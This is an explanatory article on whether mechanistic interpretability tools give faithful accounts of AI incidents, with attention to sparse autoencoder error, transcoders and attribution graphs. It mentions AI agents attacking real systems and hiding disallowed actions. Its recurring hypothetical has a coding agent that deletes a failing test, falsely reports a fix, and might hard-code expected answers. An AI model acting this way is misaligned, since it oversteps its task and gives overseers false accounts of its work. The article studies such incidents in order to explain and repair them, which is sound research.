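# Plausible but unfaithful mechanistic explanations of AI incidents

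## What is a mechanistic explanation of an AI incident, and when is it false?

A mechanistic explanation of an AI incident describes which internal parts of a model produced an unwanted behaviour, and how. For example, an agent (a language model that runs commands and uses software on its own) might enter a computer system without permission, or delete a file and hide the deletion. Logs record what the model wrote and did, but a mechanistic explanation is based on the numbers the model computed to produce its words. The study of these numbers is called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The paper repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program.

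In a statement of 3 December 2026, the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour among its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Claude and other systems have attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and that somebody needs to find out why. Investigators used to rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. This source may be becoming less useful, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

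*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists four conditions that a claim about a model's internals must meet to count as a mechanistic explanation. The claim must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain to the behaviour, and yield predictions that a test could refute. An explanation can have the right form on all four counts and still be wrong about the model, as any testable hypothesis can.

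### Activations, features and the tools that read them

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, and this list is the activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer reads the activation and adds its own contribution. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the result as a running sum. After three layers it looks like this:

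h₃ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + (Attn₂ + MLP₂) + (Attn₃ + MLP₃)

Here h₀ is the token's starting list, each Attn term is what the layer's attention brought in from other tokens, and each MLP term is what another block in the layer computed from the token itself. Because the contributions are summed, an investigator can remove one and test how much it mattered.

Single entries of an activation are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers instead look for features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one concept. An activation can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and its length along the direction for "French text", for example, measures how strongly that concept is present. Barez and colleagues regard this picture as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. They also point out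 that a direction that makes a model refuse requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal.

To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that works on the activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers z, almost all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero entry by the corresponding direction in a learned dictionary and adds up the results to get ĥ, an approximation of h. The difference, h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error. Training in the standard version minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where λ sets the balance between reducing this error and limiting the use of features. Some versions fix the number of active features per token, commonly between 32 and 150. The SAE supplies only directions and strengths. A person or another language model later gives each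 feature an English label by looking at the passages that activate it most and guessing what they have in common.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it approximates a layer's output from the layer's input. Researchers can replace some of a network's layers with transcoders to build a replacement model, a copy of the network that is easier to interpret. They use this copy to draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. The broader term circuit means any small set of connected components that supposedly carries out a behaviour.

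*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer tool that doesn't use a dictionary of features. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. One turns an activation into English text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, but it doesn't explicitly reward true sentences. A specific statement in the text that is false about the model or its input is called a confabulation.

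### Changing the model to test a guess

A feature can be active during a bad act without contributing to it, in the way that a bystander can be present at a robbery. So investigators also interfere with the computation. In an ablation they remove a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and see what changes. In activation patching they copy an activation, or part of one, from one run of the model into another, perhaps from a run on a harmless prompt into a run that went wrong. Barez and colleagues measure the effect of a set of components S on an input x in the same way for both:

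effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

M is a number computed from the model's output, such as how much higher the model scores "delete" than "edit" as its next word. The effect depends on M and on what the investigator replaced S with, and a summary of the result can easily omit both.

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. A common method uses pairs of texts that differ in one trait, such as whether the speaker stands by a correct answer or gives in to a user's objections. The researcher records the model's activation at the end of each text and averages the differences between the paired texts. Adding a multiple of that average to the activations pushes the model towards the trait, and subtracting it pushes the model away.

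### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have one without the other. The paper gives the example of a text generator trained on explanations written by people, which will produce the kind of explanations people give, with no guarantee that they match how the model reached its decision. Where legal consequences depend on the explanation, a plausible but unfaithful one "may be the worst-case scenario", according to the paper. A false explanation does little damage if nobody believes it, because nobody acts on it.

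But "the true reasoning process" needs a more precise definition. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards, following Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness if its internal steps match the model's as well. In the formal version, an explanation predicts an intermediate state sᵢ for every layer i, where the model's actual activation is xᵢ. The explanation is faithful to the extent that each sᵢ closely matches xᵢ on inputs from a stated distribution.

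Two short programs show the difference. Both add up the whole numbers from 1 to n.

```
A:  total = 0; for each whole number i from 1 to n: total = total + i
B:  total = n * (n + 1) / 2
```

Programs A and B both return 5,050 for n = 100. Program A keeps a running total (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), while program B multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Someone who described B as a loop would correctly predict its output for any positive whole number but be wrong about how it works. An engineer would discover the mistake by looking for the loop to repair it, or by trying a fractional input. For n = 2.5, A stops after adding 2 and returns 3, while B returns 4.375.

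This is why the definition mentions a distribution of data. Tests on ordinary inputs can show that an explanation agrees with the model on those inputs. Gauderis and colleagues note that checking whether it has the causes right also requires comparing the explanation and the model under interventions. They observe that behavioural accounts typically explain why a model made one particular decision, whereas mechanistic accounts aim to explain how it handles a whole class of problems. An incident investigator needs both, because they have to explain one decision and find a repair that works on future ones.

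Faithfulness also comes in degrees. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) leaves the right measure to the use at hand and allows that, for safety reasons, some kinds of input may require a perfectly faithful interpretation. For incidents a workable rule seems to be that an explanation is false when its mismatch with the model would send the repair to the wrong place. An explanation that omits some minor contributors is merely incomplete. (The trouble is that the investigator may not know which contributors are minor.)

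### From transcript to fix

Suppose a coding agent is told to make a failing test pass. It deletes the test, then reports that it has fixed the bug. The order of these steps is typical.

The investigators begin by picking a moment in the transcript to explain. They may pick the wrong one if they make the natural choice, the token at which the agent starts to write the delete command. The agent may have settled on its course two hundred steps earlier, when it read in a note that the test was unreliable. The activations at the deletion would then show only that it was carrying out a plan.

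Next the investigators need a suspected mechanism. Several fit the transcript equally well. The model may have been hiding its failure, it may have mistaken the test for an outdated duplicate, or training may have rewarded it for clean test results however it got them. Concealment comes to mind at once, because a person who did this would probably be hiding something. If the investigators look only for signs of concealment, they will not find evidence for the other explanations.

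They then run an SAE on the chosen activation and get a list of active features, one of which is labeled "concealment". The real cause may be missing from the list because it is in the SAE's reconstruction error. The label may also be too narrow. The feature might respond to anything about removing things from view, including harmless code that closes a window on a screen. Barez and colleagues add that a feature can have a clear meaning to people even if the model makes no causal use of it in later computation.

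The investigators then ablate the feature and rerun the agent a hundred times from the same point, and the number of deletions drops from sixty to ten. This drop is not proof, because if the feature represents something like "remove this", ablating it will suppress every kind of deletion, including legitimate ones. A simple control is to check whether the agent can still delete a temporary file when asked. The survey recommends controls of this sort, measuring the effect on unrelated behaviours and comparing it with the effect of ablating randomly chosen components of the same size.

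The write-up of the cause can also mislead readers, because the evidence supports a narrower claim than the one everyone wants. The team found that ablating one feature at one token reduced deletions in reruns of one transcript. Readers will remember this as showing that the model meant to deceive its user, but that is a claim about intent, and no measurement in the investigation directly supports it.

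Finally, the team might try to fix the problem by steering against the "concealment" feature in every future run. If the true cause was a habit of getting clean test results by any means, the agent may leave the test alone and write code that returns the expected answer without solving the problem. The team may not notice for some time, because a steering direction that has stopped working produces no error message. Once the incident has an official explanation, people also have less reason to keep investigating.

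Careful later work may not correct an early error. Researchers begin a mechanistic analysis by splitting the model into parts, and Gauderis and colleagues point out that if the split is bad, even perfect descriptions of the parts will not add up to an explanation of the whole.

### Why incidents are harder than laboratory cases

In the laboratory, researchers often define a behaviour by a dataset of prompts and average their measurements across it, so that the quirks of single prompts cancel out. An incident may leave only one transcript. Investigators can produce more cases by rerunning the agent or writing similar prompts, but then they have to decide which similarities matter, which already requires a theory of the cause.

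Longer outputs are harder to explain. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one specific token, and researchers still find it difficult to summarise a computation that spans many tokens. An agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens, with tool outputs and error messages in between.

After a real incident, there is also no known answer to check an explanation against. Researchers evaluating an investigative tool can train a model to misbehave in a known way, then see whether the tool's users work it out; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a benchmark of this kind. But even careful research on a clean mathematical task, without the deadline of an incident, may not settle which explanation is right. One example is work on networks trained on group operations (rules for combining elements, like adding hours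 on a clock face). The survey recounts how Chughtai and colleagues explained the learned algorithm in 2023, how Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one, and how Wu and colleagues showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

A company whose model has broken into somebody's system faces a deadline, because victims, customers and regulators want an explanation they can follow. Lindsey names "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" as one of the needs behind the Anthropic team's new work. That need is reasonable, but an account can be legible without being faithful, and readers outside the company can judge only how it reads. Barez and colleagues make a related complaint about the research field, that it often reports selected examples on which a method does well and rewards persuasive explanations over faithful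 ones. A faithful report may be disappointing, as when Anthropic searched Claude Mythos 5's training for the source of the biased reasoning in its 2026 cyber incident and could not identify a single root cause.

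## How much of a model's internal activity do sparse autoencoders miss?

In the coding agent example, the investigators could have overlooked the cause of the deletion because it lay in the part of the activation that their SAE failed to reproduce. Published figures for the size of this part range from 0.04% of the activation's variance to more than a third, partly because researchers measure it in different ways. Even with an accurate figure, an investigator can't tell from it whether the missing part mattered in a particular incident.

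### The equations

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard SAE as an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre from the activation h. Each row of the matrix W_enc then measures how strongly one feature is present, b_enc shifts the result, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, and the decoder adds b_pre back at the end.

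The loss given earlier, ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, keeps z sparse by penalising the total strength of the features. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced this penalty with TopK, a rule under which the encoder keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the others to zero. Training then only has to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖².

The usual measure of what an SAE misses is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

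Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many tokens. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always returns the average activation scores 1. The "variance explained" that papers report is 1 − FVU.

### Why sparsity forces some error

An activation has thousands of dimensions. If the SAE can use only 64 features on a token, its reconstruction of that token's activation can vary along only 64 directions, and any part of the activation outside those directions stays in the error.

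The λ penalty adds error even for features the SAE has found. Suppose an activation consists of a single feature with strength a. The SAE minimises (a − z)² + λz by setting z = a − λ/2. With λ = 2, it reconstructs a feature of strength 10 as 9 and drops a feature of strength 0.9. TopK removes this bias but still discards everything below the k-th largest entry.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are most likely to miss rare features. A feature that appears on one token in a million barely changes the average error, so training uses the dictionary entry for a more common feature instead. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent.

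Zero error isn't the goal either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one feature each. It would have an entry for every possible activation, so nobody would learn anything from it.

An SAE's error can contain a signal large enough to change what the model does. Suppose the average activation is zero and one activation h has squared length 100. If the SAE explains 85% of it, the residual h − ĥ has squared length 15. A signal of length 3 has squared length 9, so it could lie entirely in the residual and be missing from the list of active features. If later layers raise the score of "delete" relative to "edit" by one point per unit of the signal, the signal adds three points. The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so three points multiply the odds of "delete" over "edit" by e³, or about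 20.

### What researchers found in the error in 2024

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, then ran GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions in place of the real activations at one layer. Its predictions of text became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. Yet the same SAE scored 98.2% on a measure that earlier papers had used:

score = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_normal)

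L is the model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, and L_zero is the loss with the whole activation set to zero. Zeroing the activation ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the loss is 2 for the normal model, 2.2 with the SAE and 12 for the zeroed model, the score is 98%.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, which they called dark matter. They used SAEs that other teams had released for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 models. On 150,000 activations they fitted a linear map B that predicts the error from the original activation, and they tested it on another 97,000. This splits the error in two:

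h − ĥ = Bh + n

Bh is the linear error and n, the remainder, is the nonlinear error. The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. The paper's abstract says "about half", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions that the underlying statistic averages over coordinates with different variances, so it isn't a share of the total error. A separate regression predicted the error's squared length much better, at 70 to 95%. Random noise would not be this predictable. Engels and colleagues infer that SAEs mostly fail to learn certain large subspaces.

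Larger dictionaries reduced the linear error. In the middle layers that the team studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed about the same size as long as the number of active features per token didn't change. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the survey gives the team's fitted curve for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317), where width is the number of features in the dictionary. On this curve, a dictionary of about 16,000 features leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, and one of a million leaves 22%. No width would bring this below 18.6%, although that limit is an extrapolation and a better method might beat it.

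Large SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so agreement between a small and a large SAE is weaker confirmation than it seems.

The nonlinear error may contain fewer undiscovered features. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error, the SAEs left 59% of the nonlinear part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part. The features from the nonlinear part were also somewhat harder to interpret. Even so, each part damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

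In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with moving each activation the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did, which suggested that SAE errors lie in directions to which the model's predictions are especially sensitive. Engels and colleagues report that this gap disappeared in two follow-ups, by Heimersheim and Mendel and by Lee and Heimersheim, which replaced the random direction with the difference between two real activations. SAE errors then looked about as disruptive as a realistic change of the same size, which is less strange than Gurnee's result but still concerning.

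### What newer work has changed

Released SAEs still miss a substantial share of a model's internal activity. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) found that an SAE for Gemma-3-1B left 12% of the variance unexplained and one for Llama-3.2-1B left 35%, each measured at the point in the network it was made for. Both did worse at another location. The Gemma SAE left 21% unexplained on the activations entering the layer. The Llama SAE, made for the output of an MLP block, left 108% unexplained on the residual stream, which is worse than guessing the average every time.

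The bigger change concerns the measure. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that variance explained can be nearly meaningless in some models. A few entries of the activation take enormous values at certain tokens, and as a result 70 to 99.9% of all variance in the middle layers lies along one direction, called PC1. An SAE that reproduces this direction scores well whatever it does with the rest:

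FVU = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_rest

Here w₁ is the share of variance along PC1. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11% of the variance lies outside PC1, but that remainder contains nearly everything an investigator would want to read. Delisle and Tan's SAEs missed 33% of it. This adds just 0.33 × 0.0011, or about 0.0004, to the unexplained share of total variance, so the SAEs still "explained" 99.96%.

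They partly fix this by removing PC1 before training the SAE and adding it back to the output afterwards. This cut the error outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models they tested. The problem also affects released tools, to different degrees. In Gemma Scope 2, the family that includes the Gemma-3-1B SAE above, the unexplained share outside PC1 is about 2.1 times the overall unexplained share. If that ratio held for this SAE, its 12% overall would correspond to roughly 25% outside PC1.

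Newer evidence from the Jacobian lens also suggests that a small share of variance can have a large effect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the lens as a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It finds directions by measuring how changes to an activation affect the words the model goes on to produce. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, researchers at Anthropic used the lens to split the activation patterns for various concepts into two parts. The part built from lens directions held a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this part for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 5%. The experiment didn't test whether an SAE would capture the small part, but it does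 show that an SAE that explains 85% of the variance hasn't necessarily found 85% of the causes.

Some researchers would rather do without a sparse autoencoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a model's own neurons are legible enough to study directly, which would leave no reconstruction error. A response, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raises the loss by only 2.9%. This is promising, but an investigator who reads only the strongest 8% of activations still misses some of the model's computation. GPT-4's 98.2% also sounded good until Gao and colleagues converted the loss into computing power.

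### How credit passes to the visible features

Investigators can attribute behavior only to features in the autoencoder's dictionary. Suppose the coding agent's activation contains 3 units of a signal for "get clean test results by any means". The dictionary has no feature for this signal, but it does have a "test file" feature, active at strength 4, whose direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the signal's. Ablating "test file" then also removes 4 × 0.5 = 2 of the signal's 3 units. The agent deletes fewer tests because this signal is weaker, but the investigators conclude that "test file" was the cause.

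Credit can also go to a late step in a computation whose earlier steps the SAE missed. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from a project at AI Safety Camp, looked for this in Gemma-2 2B. The task was to choose the right verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls". The project built on a method by Marks and colleagues that puts the SAE errors into the circuit as unlabelled "error nodes" beside the features. It scored circuits as follows:

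F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

m is the model's preference for the correct verb form. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average value, and ∅ is the model with every component averaged out. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. (The project calls F "faithfulness", but it measures only outputs, so it is the behavioural kind.)

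When the researchers averaged out the errors at the last token in all but the final two layers, F fell to 0.13. With those errors still averaged out, restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their normal values raised F to between 0.75 and 0.85. Much of what the errors contributed apparently reached the output through those features. An investigator reading the feature list would see the subject's grammatical number appear around layer 18 and might conclude that the model worked it out there, when earlier layers had been preparing it in ways the list didn't show.

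The researchers are cautious about this result because other paths might also run through the errors. A commenter suggested that removing the errors has an effect simply because it gives later layers inputs unlike any they normally receive. But copying in the errors from a sentence with a different subject pushed the model towards the other verb form, so the errors seem to contain information about the particular sentence.

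Ablation can even make accidents of training look important. Delisle and Tan found that their SAEs rebuilt PC1 from dozens of features. Each feature also pointed partly in other directions, but those parts cancelled out when the features were added together. Ablating one feature breaks the cancellation and harms the model, so the feature looks important. In four models, removing only the part of the feature outside PC1 reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage. Delisle and Tan also retrained the SAEs from a different random start. In five models, 43 to 48 of the 50 features that had looked most important had no counterpart in the second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. Two teams writing incident reports about the same model, using the same data, could therefore blame different features.

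### When a partial account is enough

An investigator needs only the signals that drove one behaviour, not the whole activation. An SAE may capture all of those signals while missing 30% of the activation, or none of them while missing 5%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a similar attitude to the field as a whole in December 2025, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress by results. A year later Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had also moved away from its long-standing focus on breaking models down completely into interpretable components.

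The same work by Marks and colleagues in which the error nodes proved so important also includes a partial account that worked. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how they trained a profession classifier on data where gender predicted the answer perfectly. A person read the 67 features that the classifier relied on in the small model Pythia-70M and removed the 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-served group rose from 24.4% to 76%. The dictionary was incomplete, but it captured enough of the gender signal for the repair to work.

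Investigators can test whether they are in this position. They would take a run in which the agent deleted the test and a matched run in which it didn't, and split the difference between the two activations:

h_bad − h_ok = (ĥ_bad − ĥ_ok) + (e_bad − e_ok)

Here e is the SAE's error, h − ĥ. They would patch the first bracket into the harmless run, then the second, then both, and count deletions each time. Suppose patching both raises deletions from 5% to 60%. If the first bracket alone raises them to 55%, the features carry nearly all of the relevant difference. If the second alone does, the cause is in the SAE's error, which the feature list doesn't cover. Later layers are nonlinear, so the separate effects needn't add up to the joint one. As a control, they could also patch in error differences of the same length from unrelated pairs of runs, as the follow-ups to Gurnee's experiment suggest.

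Results should be reported case by case, because an investigator with one transcript needs to know whether the circuit works on that transcript. In the verb experiment, a circuit of about 1,000 components had an average F of 0.83. The average fell to 0.53 after the researchers dropped the prompts on which the full model was unsure. The circuit worked well on about half of the remaining prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

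## Does a replacement model compute the way the real network does?

A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at one place in a network, but it doesn't show how one feature led to another. In the coding agent example, investigators would want to know whether the note about the unreliable test prompted the deletion or merely came before it. Researchers use attribution graphs to answer questions like this, but a graph describes a replacement model, which may compute the same output in a different way from the real network.

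### How researchers build an attribution graph

SAE features are hard to trace from layer to layer because an MLP block lies between them. The block is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gets around this by replacing the block itself with a transcoder. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones:

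a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, a_ℓ is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction of the MLP block's output y_ℓ. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training balances error against sparsity, as for an SAE, but over all layers at once. The Anthropic team trained a transcoder with 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and one with 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The normalised reconstruction errors were about 11.5% and 21.7%.

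The researchers then replace every MLP block with the transcoder and leave the attention layers unchanged. The replacement model can run by itself, but errors in early layers carry into later ones. Ameisen and colleagues tested the 18-layer version on passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top choice matched the original's 50% of the time. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 small, and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The three studies used different prompts, so these figures don't show how much the method has improved.

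A replacement model that often picks a different word from the original is a poor guide to an incident, so researchers correct it for the one prompt they want to explain. They run the original model on that prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors it uses to rescale activations, and hold both fixed in the replacement model. At every layer and token, they also add the transcoder's error, y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ, as a constant. The resulting "local replacement model" matches the original's output and every one of its activations on that prompt.

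Freezing the attention patterns and rescaling factors also makes the direct effect of one feature on another easy to calculate:

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

a_s is the strength of the source feature, and w_s→t is the total weight of the connections from it to the target. If a "Dallas" feature has strength 5 and the weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.6, the edge between them has a value of 3. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the candidate output tokens and for the errors. An error node has edges going out but none coming in, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.

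Features also affect the output through other features. To count these indirect effects, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is now the matrix of scaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

They use B to prune the graph, keeping the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. Some researchers also limit the graph before pruning it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for example, traces only the 7,500 most influential features. Finally, a person labels the remaining features and groups similar ones by hand, because Ameisen and colleagues found no automated method that grouped them well enough. The diagram in a write-up is therefore a person's summary of the pruned graph, which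 describes the corrected replacement model.

### Why equal output is weak evidence

The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error terms would produce it for any transcoder. Suppose an MLP block outputs 10 on some prompt. A good transcoder predicts 9, and the error node adds 1. A transcoder with random weights predicts −4, and the error node adds 14, so the total is again 10. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation that matches a curve at one point and diverges from it farther away.

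The error nodes show how much the features leave out, which the team measured with two scores. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that researchers can trace back to the prompt. If 20% of the input at each step comes from error nodes, completeness is 80%, but after three steps only 0.8³, or about 51%, of the influence traces back to the prompt.

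For one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completed with "telephone", the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Neither score would detect a wrong mechanism, because a transcoder that predicted every output perfectly by the wrong method would score 1 on both.

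### The absolute-value example

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can come to use the wrong method. The network in his example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using two neurons for each number:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

For x_i = −0.7, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. When Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, it recovered almost exactly these neurons. He then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional feature:

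y += p × ReLU(λ(p·x) − b)

This "datapoint feature" activates on p and outputs p. The network has no such component and handles p one number at a time, as it does every other input. The transcoder learned the feature because training rewards sparsity, and the feature lets it represent p with one active feature instead of three.

To see the consequences, consider only the first three numbers, ignore negative values, and set λ = 1 and b = 2. The datapoint feature's strength is then x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, or zero if that is negative. In Olah's transcoder the ordinary features also shifted so that they stopped activating on p. A simple version of the shifted feature for the first number is ReLU(x₁ − (x₂ + x₃)/2), with matching features for the other two. The network and this transcoder give:

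| Input | Network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), the repeated point | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) |
| (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

In the third row, the inputs add up to 2.4, so the datapoint feature has strength 0.4. The ordinary features are all zero because each number equals the average of the other two.

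Someone who tested only inputs like those in the first two rows would find no mistakes. An attribution graph for p would have zero error and perfect scores, and would show a single feature producing all three outputs. Agent transcripts contain a lot of text that recurs word for word, such as system prompts and tool instructions. A transcoder trained on them could plausibly learn such features, although Olah's example doesn't test that.

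### Matching the Jacobian

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the network and the transcoder respond to small changes. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes per unit of change in each input. At p, the network and the datapoint feature have these Jacobians:

```
network:   1 0 0      datapoint feature:   1 1 1
           0 1 0                           1 1 1
           0 0 1                           1 1 1
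```

If the first input rises slightly, only the network's first output rises, but the datapoint feature raises all three. Olah added a penalty to training, ‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖², which sums the squared differences between the two Jacobians. For the datapoint feature, the penalty equals 6, because six entries that should be 0 are 1. Computing whole Jacobians for a large model would take a lot of computation, so he compared their effects on random vectors instead.

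The penalty removed the datapoint feature, though the features for the first three numbers remained slightly shifted. Olah sees two difficulties with using the penalty more widely. Training might satisfy it with features that have large weights but barely activate. A real network also packs many concepts into shared neurons, which blurs its Jacobian, so a perfect match may not be desirable. He asks readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

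In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026), Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely the Jacobians of real transcoders match those of the MLP blocks they replace. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same pattern. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that copied a single neuron of the original model. The remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own and tended not to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

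Because of the blurring Olah describes, a similarity of 0.3 doesn't mean that 70% of the mechanism is wrong. The 0.05 figure is more worrying, because an investigator who builds an account around features that don't copy neurons has little evidence that the network computes with them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a model keeping only the most active neurons, with a small trained correction, predicted the original's output better than transcoders did. This supports Cammarata's case for studying neurons directly. But transcoders were much better at finding specific two-word phrases. The chosen feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure how far the original model really represents such features, and they tested only small changes, not full interventions.

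### Skipped steps and known mechanisms

Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, tests one on a hand-built network that evaluates a true-or-false function in two steps. The first layer computes whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second checks whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced the answers perfectly with features that went straight from the inputs to the final result.

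Anthropic's sparsity penalty helps explain this. It depends on the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined end to end. If a feature writes equally strongly to four layers, its joined vector is √4 = 2 times as long as that of a feature that writes to only one, so its penalty is roughly twice as large. Four separate features would have four times the penalty. Training therefore favours early features that write directly to later layers, whether or not the network takes that shortcut.

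Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar effect. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but they acknowledged that the simplification could hide real interactions between the Copenhagen and Denmark features.

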